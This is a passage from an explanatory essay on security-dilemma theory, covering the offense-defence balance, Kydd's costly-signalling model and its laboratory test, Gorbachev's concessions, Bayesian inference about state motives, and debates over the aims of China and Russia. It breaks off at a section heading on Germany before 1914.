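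Van Evera counts three American wars with other great powers in two centuries, compared with an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Prussia or Germany. This fits the theory, but he acknowledges that democracy and the lack of a border with another great power could also explain the difference.

### The cult of the offensive

The years from 1890 to 1918 are especially important because Van Evera thinks they are the only period when beliefs about the ease of attack contradicted reality. In an earlier article, *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), he argued that European armies had glorified attack and persuaded civilians that it would win the next war. He considered this belief a principal cause of the First World War.

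Jervis traces the belief that attack was easier than defence to Prussia's quick victories under its minister Otto von Bismarck, which led observers to expect more wars of the same kind. By July 1914 both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, machine guns and trenches gave defenders an enormous advantage, and railways let them bring reinforcements to a threatened point faster than invaders could. In Jervis's account, Germany could have been much safer behind strong defences, but its leaders did not know it.

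Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, replied that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and provoked it anyway because they wanted to dominate the continent. He also denied that they attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. Part of his evidence came from the historian Stig Förster, who found that senior officers expected battles of attrition if they did not win quickly. German planners also decided not to invade the Netherlands so that Germany could keep trading through a neutral neighbour, which would have mattered little in a war of a few weeks.

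Officers disagreed about how long a war would last. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Alfred von Schlieffen, an earlier chief of the German general staff, was convinced that Germany could beat France within weeks. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, came to expect a long war. 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* (2025) says recent historians have overturned the idea of a general "short war illusion". The French general Ferdinand Foch, for instance, praised attack but wrote that modern wars consumed all of a nation's resources.

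An officer might expect a long war and still think that attack had the advantage, believing that the army that seized the most ground at the start would be better placed to win. Lieber's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that Germany attacked because it expected an easy victory than against the claim that its officers put too much faith in attack. If Germany's leaders did understand the strength of defence, fear of a sudden invasion is a poor explanation for their decision to attack, though fear of long-term decline could still have driven them.

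### When easier attack can leave states better off

Most theorists assume that states are worse off when attack is easier. Bressler and colleagues dispute this with a model that extends Fearon's work on the cost of staying armed. In the model, two equal states can keep the peace with few arms if defence has a large advantage. As attack becomes easier, they need more arms to deter each other, until deterrence fails and they fight.

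Beyond that point, making attack even easier can improve the states' average welfare. Being the attacker then matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars are also shorter and more decisive. Average welfare is therefore highest when defence is very strong, lowest in the middle, and somewhat higher again when attack is very strong.

In the simplest version, each state has an income of 1 per period and spends *a* of it on arms. Let *v* be the value of the issues they dispute, *t* the value of the other's territory, and *d* the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. War costs the winner *c* in every period, and the loser disappears. Peace is worth

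(1 − *a* + *v*/2) / (1 − *d*),

while a war that a state would win with probability *p* is worth

1 − *a* + *p*[*v* − *c* + *d*(1 + *t*)] / (1 − *d*).

Suppose *d* is 0.9, *c* is 0.1, *v* is 0.4 and *t* is 0.5. If arms take half of each state's income, peace is worth 7 to each state and a war at even odds is worth 8.75. The winner no longer needs an army, because it has no rival left. The 8.75 is an average over winning and losing, and the loser gets nothing after the war.

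Under these formulas, easy attack could also give states that want nothing from each other a reason to fight. If *v* and *t* are both zero and each state spends a quarter of its income on arms, peace is worth 7.5. Attacking is worth only 4.75 at even odds, but 7.95 if the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A security seeker might then attack for the reason Powell described, to stop paying for deterrence. If neither state had any arms to pay for, peace would be worth 10 and even certain victory would be worth only 9. The motive for conquest therefore depends on the two states already being heavily armed against each other.

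Bressler and colleagues see Qin's conquest of China as a decisive war that ended a long and costly rivalry, whereas Van Evera uses the same events to show how international order broke down. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, partly because leaders have often overestimated their chances of quick victory, as in Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. They add that states could get the same benefits without war by agreeing to form a federation.

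### Drones and the cost of attack

The widespread use of drones in Ukraine has renewed interest in whether cheap weapons favour defenders. Analysts asked a similar question after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Jervis reported that an anti-tank missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about $500,000. Early studies concluded that defence had regained the advantage, but later ones cast doubt on this, and Jervis could not reach a firm judgment.

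The price of a weapon is only part of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. A defender may need many drones to destroy one vehicle, and an attacker can also use drones or counter them. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, apply the ratio's logic to Taiwan, looking at cost, territorial goals and how well each side uses its forces. They argue that drones could help Taiwan by increasing an invader's losses and disrupting its supplies, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them under pressure and adapt its tactics.

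## Whether a security seeker can prove its motives

In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that states that want only security can show this to each other, and so do not fight. Even when attack is easy, they have little to fear once each knows what the other wants. A peaceful government can cut its forces, pass up an easy conquest or buy weapons that are useful only for defence. It can also adopt a peaceful ideology in front of voters who would punish it for breaking its word. A greedy government would be reluctant to take these steps because they make later expansion harder.

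If Kydd is right, a state that could take such steps but never does is probably greedy, and its neighbours have good reason to arm against it. Serious conflict would then require a greedy state, as Schweller held, although Kydd accepts that security seekers may fear each other at first.

### A game in two rounds

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) turned this idea into a model of costly signals, which are acts that reveal a state's type because a state of another type would be unwilling to perform them. He concluded that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. He returned to the model in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. The version below uses payoffs from Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

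Two states choose twice between cooperating and competing. Each knows its own type but not the other's.

| | Both cooperate | It competes, the other cooperates | Both compete | It cooperates, the other competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Greedy state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

These are the payoffs for the second round, and those in the first round are *a* times as large. If *a* is 0.5, the first round might be a trade treaty that matters half as much as the later security treaty. Let *t* be each state's estimate of the chance that the other is a security seeker. In a single round, a security seeker would cooperate only if *t* was at least one half, the same threshold found earlier for the Stag Hunt. The two-round game shows what states can do when *t* is below one half.

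The signal works if security seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy states do not. A security seeker cooperates in the second round only with a state that cooperated in the first.

A greedy state that imitates a security seeker in the first round gives up *a* whatever its neighbour does. Against a security seeker it gets *a* instead of 2*a*, and against another greedy state it gets −*a* instead of 0. In return it can exploit a trusting neighbour in the second round, which is worth 2 if the neighbour is a security seeker. The average gain from imitation is therefore 2*t*, and a greedy state will refuse to imitate if

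*a* ≥ 2*t*.

A security seeker that cooperates in the first round, rather than competing, gains *a* now and 2 later if its neighbour is also a security seeker. If the neighbour is greedy, it loses *a*. It will dare to cooperate if

*t*(*a* + 2) ≥ (1 − *t*)*a*,

which, for *t* below one half, is the same as

*a* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

If *t* is one third, the signal works for stakes between 2/3 and 2. The upper limit is the lower limit divided by 1 − 2*t*. Because 1 − 2*t* is less than 1, the upper limit is always above the lower one, so the signal works for some range of stakes however low the trust.

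| Trust (*t*) | Greedy states imitate below | Security seekers hold back above |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.9 | 9 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.0204 |

Kydd concluded in 2005 that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The table supports him, but it also shows how precisely very distrustful states would have to set the stakes. Suppose two governments each put the chance that the other is a security seeker at 10 per cent, and a mediator who thinks the figure is 15 per cent proposes a first agreement. The mediator would choose stakes between 0.3 and 0.43, which is more than either government would risk.

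If the stakes are below this range, greedy states sometimes cooperate in the first round so they can exploit the other state in the second, which makes cooperation weaker evidence of a state's motives, and if the stakes are above it, neither state cooperates. At every level of trust and stakes, there is also an equilibrium in which both states compete in both rounds. Kydd sets it aside because he thinks sufficiently trusting security seekers would not choose it when they could do better, but the mathematics alone does not rule it out.

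### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. The computer paired players at random and gave each the payoffs of either a security seeker ("benign") or a greedy state ("hostile"). Players knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round, in which a player could earn up to a dollar. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and earned 50 cents if they guessed the partner's type correctly.

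Costly signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals. About half of all players would have been benign if the three levels of trust were equally common, so a signal was therefore weak evidence that its sender was benign. At the highest stakes, benign players sent nearly 85 per cent of the signals, but they also signalled less often. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes had been intermediate.

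They still cooperated much less than the model predicted. The model had every benign pair cooperating in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all trust levels combined, the highest cooperation rate at any stakes was just over 40 per cent. With high trust, it reached 54 per cent. When trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes.

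Some players were more pessimistic than the evidence justified. When cooperation was the better choice, given how other participants behaved, benign players still competed in the first round 43 per cent of the time. At high trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average and competing 65. Yoder and Haynes also found that, after a partner cooperated, players who had competed raised their trust less than those who had cooperated. The players who had competed guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated.

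Offensive realists hold that anarchy forces every state to assume the worst. In the experiment, people under identical rules behaved differently, so the rules alone cannot explain why some assumed the worst. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but may describe how some people act. This supports Brooks's complaint that neorealists rely on a psychological assumption about fear.

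The low rates of cooperation are harder to apply to governments. Experienced officials might reason better than students, in which case the model would predict their behaviour more accurately. But officials don't know the exact odds that a rival is benign, and no experimenter sets the stakes of their first agreement.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical case is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. In Kydd's account, Gorbachev reassured the West by doing things that an expansionist leader would not have done. The first important signal was the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev made substantial concessions on verification and shorter-range missiles to get it. Kydd's book then discusses the withdrawal from Afghanistan, political liberalisation at home,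 the decision to let Eastern European allies go their own way, and German unification.

In his December *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, Gorbachev (1988) announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991, and it would withdraw assault landing and river-crossing units. The choice of units mattered as much as the number of soldiers, because an army planning to invade Western Europe would have needed tanks and a way across rivers.

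Gorbachev's promised cut of 500,000 troops looks like a smaller signal when compared with the forces that would remain. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put Soviet forces at 5,096,000, so the cut was just under 10 per cent. The Los Angeles Times (1988) pointed out that only 50,000 of the 500,000 were to come from the three Eastern European countries, and Gorbachev had not said how many of those would leave East Germany, where they most threatened NATO. The Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* notes that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still have exceeded NATO's.

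An expansionist leader might also have had reasons to make the offer. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, a January 1989 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the speech served a military purpose as well as a political one. The Soviet economy was struggling, and a pause might have let the country compete better later. A greedy state would also have welcomed anything that made it harder for its rivals to maintain defence spending. Senior Italian officials complained to an American envoy that the offer would have this effect because the public would see the Soviet threat as shrinking, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018).

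A series of concessions can be more convincing than any one of them. Suppose an observer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the Soviet leadership wanted only security, and that an expansionist leadership would be a quarter as likely as a security-seeking one to make each concession. One concession would raise the estimate to 31 per cent, a second to 64 and a third to 88. This assumes that each concession was independent evidence. A leadership playing for time might have planned all three together, in which case the second and third would add little.

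Gorbachev's later concessions are much harder to explain this way. The Soviet Union let its allies leave and accepted a united Germany, giving up land and position that it could not expect to recover easily. The sequence therefore fits Kydd's theory, in which states build trust on smaller matters before risking larger ones. The sequence does not show whether earlier Soviet leaders were also security seekers who failed to prove it. Kydd's model takes motives as given, so it cannot explain why Gorbachev's aims differed from theirs, if they did.

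### The exposure of the sender

The actions that would best demonstrate a security seeker's motives often leave it more vulnerable to attack. A state that disarms to prove its good intentions may find that its neighbour is greedy. Montgomery argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that defensive realists had paid too little attention to this danger.

Montgomery disputes the view, held by many theorists, that reassurance is easiest in the safest of Jervis's four worlds, where defence has the advantage and defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Suppose forts protect a border more cheaply than tanks do. A security seeker will build forts, but a greedy state also has a border to protect and may build them too. Building forts is then little evidence of a state's motives, and the security seeker has to make some larger concession to show that it isn't greedy.

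Montgomery argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if offensive and defensive forces can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. A security seeker can then choose defensive weapons without losing any protection, while a greedy state still has reason to want offensive ones. If Van Evera is right that defence has usually been easier in modern times, these conditions have been uncommon.

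Montgomery's examples are the Anglo-German naval race, the earlier Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts, and Gorbachev's arms policies. The Soviet Union could safely make Gorbachev's cuts of December 1988 because it would still have the larger army, but for the same reason the cuts did not prove that it had given up the option of attacking.

Kydd's model already includes the danger of exploitation, since a security seeker that trusts a greedy state loses *a*. He answers it with a smaller first step. Montgomery's argument therefore casts doubt on whether real military choices come in the right sizes, but it does not refute the mathematics. A treaty worth a twentieth of a country's security is easier to devise in theory than in practice. Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further and finds that great powers are always in the security dilemma and that it almost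 invariably makes them compete. Gorbachev's withdrawal from Eastern Europe is at least one large exception.

### Why resolve is easier to show than restraint

States also use costly signals to convince others that they will fight. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, asks why scholars readily accept that threats can be credible but still debate whether reassurance can be. He concludes that reassurance is harder but still possible.

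A security seeker has trouble proving its motives partly because power shifts. A weak but rising state has to behave well whatever it wants, because stronger states could hold it back. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers knew that an ambitious China would have behaved the same way while it was still growing. A rising state's threats are easier to believe, because a state that is willing to fight over an issue while it is weak will probably be more willing when it is strong.

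Kydd's result that the range never closes depends on the assumption that greedy states do not gain much more from waiting. Suppose a greedy state expects to become stronger, so that exploiting its neighbour in the second round would bring it 6 instead of 2. It would then imitate a security seeker unless *a* was at least 6*t*. If *t* is one third, the lower limit rises from 2/3 to 2, which is also the most a security seeker will risk. The range shrinks to a single point, and any prize above 6 would close it. At 10 per cent trust, any prize above 2.5 would close it.

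Yoder also compares the burdens that signals place on an honest sender. A leader who threatens war in public may lose office for backing down, but a leader who means the threat never faces that risk. Sending troops to a disputed area costs money, but it also helps a government that intends to fight there. Reassurance usually has drawbacks even for honest states. A government that cuts its army to calm one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others. Kydd's peaceful ideology has a similar drawback, because voters who hold a government to it might object when it stands up to a third country. Hawkish voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint.

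Even honest states may therefore hold back. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open world economy. Britain could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed that economy or were happy to let Britain maintain it.

It can also be unclear which issue a signal concerns. China may want control of the South China Sea for its resources, military advantage, command of trade routes or national identity. The United States would worry much more about some of these motives than others, so an ambitious China would have reason to stress the harmless ones, much as Nazi Germany presented its early expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. In bargaining, by contrast, states have reason to be honest about their priorities. During the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise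 to defend Berlin more believable.

Yoder suggests that the state receiving the signals can sometimes help. It might adopt a policy of limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that a greedy state gains less from deception. In the modified game, if this reduced the greedy state's prize from 6 to 3, the lower limit would fall from 2 to 1 and the signal could work again, but a peaceful rising state would face some containment too. Alternatively, the declining state could withdraw from a region and watch how the rising state uses its new freedom.

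### Domestic decisions as signals

According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue in a 2026 article, *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, that domestic policies are often more useful than steps such as arms reductions for building trust between rivals. They reason that such policies can reveal a state's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation.

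In the two-round game, suppose each government can make a reform that is worth *a* to a security seeker and −*a* to a greedy government, whatever the other state does. A security seeker would make the reform however high the stakes, because the other state couldn't exploit it. A greedy government would imitate it only if the trust it might gain outweighed the loss, so it would still refuse when *a* was at least 2*t*. The lower limit on *a* is the same as before, but there is no longer an upper limit. Two rivals with almost no trust could therefore begin with a dramatic reform instead of searching for a tiny agreement of exactly the right size.

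Gorbachev made several such changes before or alongside his military concessions. In 1986 his government released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. It issued about 1,000 exit visas to Soviet Jews that year and 80,000 in 1988. It also allowed more open public debate and legalised some private enterprise. These policies carried political risks for the Soviet leadership, but their value did not depend much on whether the United States cut its own forces. If they began to build trust before the missile treaty, Kydd's sequence starts too late.

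The political risk to the leaders may itself have mattered. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that policymakers judging a signal look for evidence that the sender's leaders have endangered their own position by giving up some control over politics at home, and that costs alone do not explain which signals they believe. Gorbachev's reforms would meet this standard better than a troop cut that he could present to his generals as a saving.

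Domestic signals are convincing only if a government's policies at home are related to what it wants abroad, and the connection is often weak. A state could free its newspapers and still want its neighbour's province. Policies that reassure one observer may alarm another. After army officers led by Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried about Park's past communist ties and at first withheld their support. His suppression of communists and his economic reforms then helped to win it. The crackdown was evidence that his government would side with the United States, but it provided little evidence about whether South Korea would have expanded if it had felt safe.

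## Whether outsiders can tell motives from behaviour

Governments mostly have to judge a rival by acts it never intended as signals. When the rival builds a port, moves a division or seizes an island, foreign analysts try to work out why, but a greedy state and a frightened one might have done the same thing. Social scientists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two explanations predict the same behaviour, so analysts cannot use that behaviour to choose between them.

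The equivalence is usually only partial, and Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can measure how much an act reveals. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be greedy or a pure security seeker. The state then builds up its army, which a greedy state would do with probability 0.9 and a security seeker with probability 0.6. The chance that it is greedy becomes

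0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

Now suppose that instead of arming, the state annexes a province, which a greedy state would do with probability 0.8 and a security seeker with probability 0.1. The chance that it is greedy becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89.

A greedy state is 1.5 times as likely as a security seeker to carry out the build-up, and 8 times as likely to carry out the annexation. An observer would need to see about five independent build-ups to get as much evidence of greed as the one annexation gives.

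Observers who start from different beliefs can reason correctly and still disagree. After the annexation, someone who had put the chance of greed at 10 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent, while someone who had started at 90 per cent would be almost certain of it. In practice they would also disagree about how strongly an annexation indicates greed, because nobody knows how often frightened states annex provinces.

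### Observations that separate the two types

Some kinds of evidence are much less likely from one type of state than from the other.

| Observation | Suggests security | Suggests greed | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gain is cheap but adds no safety | The state declines it | The state takes it | A greedy state may be waiting for something better |
| Others remove a fear the state has stated | Its demands stop | Its demands continue or grow | The state may doubt that the concession will last |
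| A disputed place has no military value | The state gives it up | The state pays heavily for it | The state may fear that yielding would invite more demands |
| Historians can compare private records with public speech | Officials discuss threats in private too | Officials discuss prizes in private and threats in public | Officials may believe their own excuses |

The first test works only if the gain is easy to make, since strong defences restrain greedy states too. Private records are often the best evidence, but they usually become available decades after a government has had to choose its policy.

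### What leaders and intelligence services look at

In a 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, and a 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge their adversaries. She examined British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She asked whether observers relied on an adversary's military strength, on costly actions such as withdrawing from a war, or on whatever their own beliefs and jobs led them to notice.

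Yarhi-Milo found most support for the explanation she calls selective attention. Political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid experiences, especially meetings with the other side's leaders. Intelligence organisations relied on counts of weapons and troops, where they had the most expertise.

Reagan regarded Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987. Gorbachev's acceptance of the missile treaty began to change his mind, and the withdrawal from Afghanistan and proposals for competitive elections persuaded him in 1988. But Reagan also gave great weight to the trust he had developed in Gorbachev over four summits. He was impressed when people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, a gesture that demanded little of the Soviet Union.

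Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, followed the same events and did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its long-term aggressive designs. In Bayesian terms, he thought an expansionist Soviet Union would have been about as likely to make these concessions as a peaceful one.

The American intelligence agencies changed their view of Soviet intentions later than Reagan did. In their joint estimates, they treated Gorbachev's policies as tactical until mid-1989, and five days after the Berlin Wall fell they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in these estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used those forecasts to infer intentions.

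British officials also used different kinds of evidence to judge Germany. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, concluded by mid-1934, partly from Hitler's writings and German broadcasts, that Hitler was determined to revise the order in Eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain trusted his own impressions, and after meeting Hitler in September 1938 he wrote that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. The military chiefs counted German forces and estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

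Chamberlain abandoned his view in March 1939, when Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Hitler had told him he wanted only to unite Germans, and the Munich settlement had already given Germany the mainly German-speaking Sudetenland. The occupation was therefore much better evidence of unlimited aims than Germany's earlier moves had been. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, pointed out that this was the first time Germany had used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans.

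Chamberlain and Reagan used much the same method, with far better results for Reagan. A favourable impression is weak evidence if a skilled deceiver can make one as easily as an honest leader. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right. She also distinguishes a state's intentions, meaning its plans, from the motives behind them.

### Rosato's case against confidence

Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can never be confident that their rivals have peaceful intentions. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he points out that only a few people know a government's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. A state planning aggression has reason to look peaceful, while a peaceful state may try to look aggressive to deter attack.

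He also rejects the usual indirect clues to a state's motives. Great powers seldom make large arms cuts, and the governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive. International institutions have rarely punished powerful members for breaking their rules. Even knowing that a state wants only security would not rule out aggression, because it might plan to become safe by eliminating its rivals.

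Rosato considers future motives an even bigger problem, since new leaders may want different things. Suppose an observer is 95 per cent sure that a neighbour is a security seeker, but there is a 3 per cent chance each year that it will turn permanently greedy. Without new evidence, the observer should be only 70 per cent sure after ten years and 52 per cent sure after twenty.

These are good reasons not to be certain, but a state may not need certainty to cooperate. In the earlier example based on Glaser's theory, 57 per cent confidence was enough. Rosato's argument, like the worst-case planning that Brooks criticised, leads to constant competition only if misplaced trust would be disastrous.

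Yarhi-Milo's findings contradict the claim that leaders always assume the worst, but they do not show that leaders' confidence was justified. According to its publisher, Rosato's 2021 book argues that the two superpowers mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage even at the end of the Cold War. The American intelligence estimates fit this description better than Reagan's views do.

### What China wants

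China's official texts contain a lot of evidence about its aims, but scholars disagree about how much weight to give it. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) used 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by President Xi Jinping to study three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power with limited, long-standing aims, and that its leaders care more about regime stability than expansion.

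The shorter essay *What China Doesn't Want* (2025) reports that the phrase about the rise of the East had appeared in only 32 articles in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It also examines 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers and finds no stated wish for China to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

The journal International Security published four letters in reply in its summer 2026 issue. Gruffydd-Jones (2026, *Correspondence*) objected that the data show what China says it wants, which may differ from what it wants. According to the summary of Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026, *Correspondence*), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it.

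Bayes's rule supports Gruffydd-Jones's objection. If a China with limited aims would deny seeking hegemony with probability 0.95, and an ambitious China would do so with probability 0.9, the denial raises the probability of limited aims only from 50 to 51 per cent. Kang and colleagues answer that the party also teaches these messages to schoolchildren, so they at least show what it wants its people to believe. The newsletter Pekingnology, in *What Does China Want?*, adds that saturating the public with a message makes it politically harder to contradict later. That would make the message a costly signal, but the party could use the schools and newspapers it controls to teach a new one.

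China's conduct on land is better evidence. According to Kang and colleagues, it does not claim almost four million square kilometres once ruled by the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. In the 1960s it gave up the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby to settle a dispute with North Korea, and it signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. Retaking land from Russia, however, would mean attacking a nuclear power, so China's restraint there is weaker evidence of its motives than its restraint toward Mongolia or Tajikistan.

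China's record at sea looks less restrained. According to one passage in the letters, even if Beijing's goals have not changed, it has taken more risks as its strength has grown, and Kang and colleagues seriously overlook its clashes with neighbours. Kang and colleagues had already noted in their essay that China's claims in the South China Sea appeared on an official map in 1948, before the Communists took power. Both accounts could be right. A state with a fixed claim will press it harder once doing so becomes easier, and so will a state whose ambitions are growing.

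The American withdrawal from bases in the Philippines in 1992 is a partial test of how China acts when a possible threat recedes. By early 1995 China had occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. Fear of nearby American forces does not easily explain why China acted then. But China already claimed the reef, so the occupation is stronger evidence against a purely defensive motive than against limited aims.

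Kang and colleagues write that Chinese leaders would want unification with Taiwan even if the island had no military or economic value. This supports their view that the claim is old and limited, but it also implies that China would keep the claim even if its safety were guaranteed. That would make the claim greedy, unless Taiwan already belongs to China.

Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, argue that China acts out of fear because Beijing believes the United States wants to break up the country and end Communist Party rule. In their account, each government mistakenly infers the other's aims from its capabilities. They cite a May 2025 security white paper that calls the party's hold on power "the most fundamental thing", and a 2024 survey in which 87.5 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the United States wanted to contain China's development.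 If they are right, China is a security seeker mainly in the sense that its rulers want to keep power, and better protection of its borders might do little to calm them.

Doshi (2021), by contrast, argues in *The long game* that China has pursued three successive strategies to displace the United States from regional and global order. In *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations), Minran Liu asks what evidence would change the minds of people who think China seeks dominance, since they can treat its arms, its anger at American deployments and even its fear of containment as signs of ambition.

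Each side's argument implies which Chinese behaviour would weaken it. Kang and colleagues rely on China's claims staying fixed, so a claim to new territory or an attempt to reopen the treaties with Vietnam would count heavily against their argument. Doshi's reading would become much harder to defend if the United States pulled back from Asia and China made little effort to control its neighbours' policies. Taking Taiwan would not decide between the two readings, because both expect China to want it. Any demands China made afterwards would be more informative.

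### Russia's war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that it was willing to use force on a large scale, but observers still dispute the motive. The security interpretation is that Russia fought mainly to keep Ukraine out of NATO and Western forces away from the Russian border. The imperial interpretation is that it fought because its leaders thought Ukraine, or much of it, belonged to Russia.

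The best evidence for the security reading is that Russian officials objected to Ukraine joining NATO long before the war, in private as well as in public. In 2008 William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, warned Washington in a confidential message that Ukrainian membership was the brightest red line for the Russian elite, including President Vladimir Putin's liberal critics. In December 2021 Russia demanded a written promise that NATO would not expand further. In talks in spring 2022, its negotiators discussed a treaty that would have made Ukraine permanently neutral.

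Even the proposed treaty fits both greed and security-seeking. Russia wanted Ukraine to accept strict limits on its army, which would have reduced any threat to Russia but also made a later invasion easier.

The strongest evidence for the imperial reading is Russia's annexation of Ukrainian land. In September 2022 it declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including cities its army did not hold. Russia did not need to annex them to keep Ukraine neutral, and doing so made an agreement on neutrality harder to reach. Putin had written in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land.

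Reuters reported in September 2022 that, as the war began, a Russian envoy told Putin that Ukraine had provisionally agreed to stay out of NATO, and that Putin went ahead anyway. The Kremlin denied the report. If it is accurate, Russia kept fighting after Ukraine had offered to remove the threat Russia said it feared, though Putin might have doubted that Ukraine would keep its word.

Russia did not attack Finland when it joined NATO in April 2023, even though this more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. Supporters of the security reading can answer that Ukraine matters more to Russia's defence and that the Russian army was already busy there. Rendall counts Putin's Russia among history's reckless aggressors and warns that theories that treat such states as security seekers may give imperialism false legitimacy.

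The two sides often treat evidence for one motive as evidence against the other. This is a mistake if Russia had both motives, as Glaser suggests. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Russia was only greedy, only insecure, or both. The table uses invented probabilities for two pieces of evidence, which it treats as independent.

| Type of Russia | Claims Ukraine as its own | Warns privately about NATO | Chance after both |
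|---|---|---|---|
| Only greedy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Only insecure | 0.1 | 0.8 | 9% |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% |

Each piece of evidence counts against one of the pure types, greedy or security-seeking, and makes the mixed type more likely. Outsiders still cannot tell from this evidence which motive was necessary for the invasion.

If Russia refused a reliable guarantee of Ukrainian neutrality in order to keep the annexed land, that would weaken the security reading. An offer to return the land in exchange for neutrality would weaken the imperial reading, provided its conditions did not leave Ukraine defenceless. Records of what Putin and his advisers told each other in the winter of 2021–22 would be better evidence than either the refusal or the offer, but the Kremlin has not opened them.

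## Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941

Historians have long been able to read what German leaders wrote in July 1914 and what Japanese leaders told each other in the autumn of 1941, but they still disagree about why the two governments went to war. Leaders in both countries feared decline, wanted more than they had and resented their country's rank, so it is hard to tell which motive mattered for which decision.

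### From the navy laws to the war of 1914

Germany fought no war against another great power between 1871 and 1914. The behavior to explain is its naval build-up, which alarmed Britain, and its later decision to fight Russia and France together. A navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the target to 38.

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's closest ally. A week later Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. After Russia mobilised in Serbia's defence, Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. Germany then invaded neutral Belgium to reach France, and Britain joined the war.

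### Fischer's thesis of planned expansion

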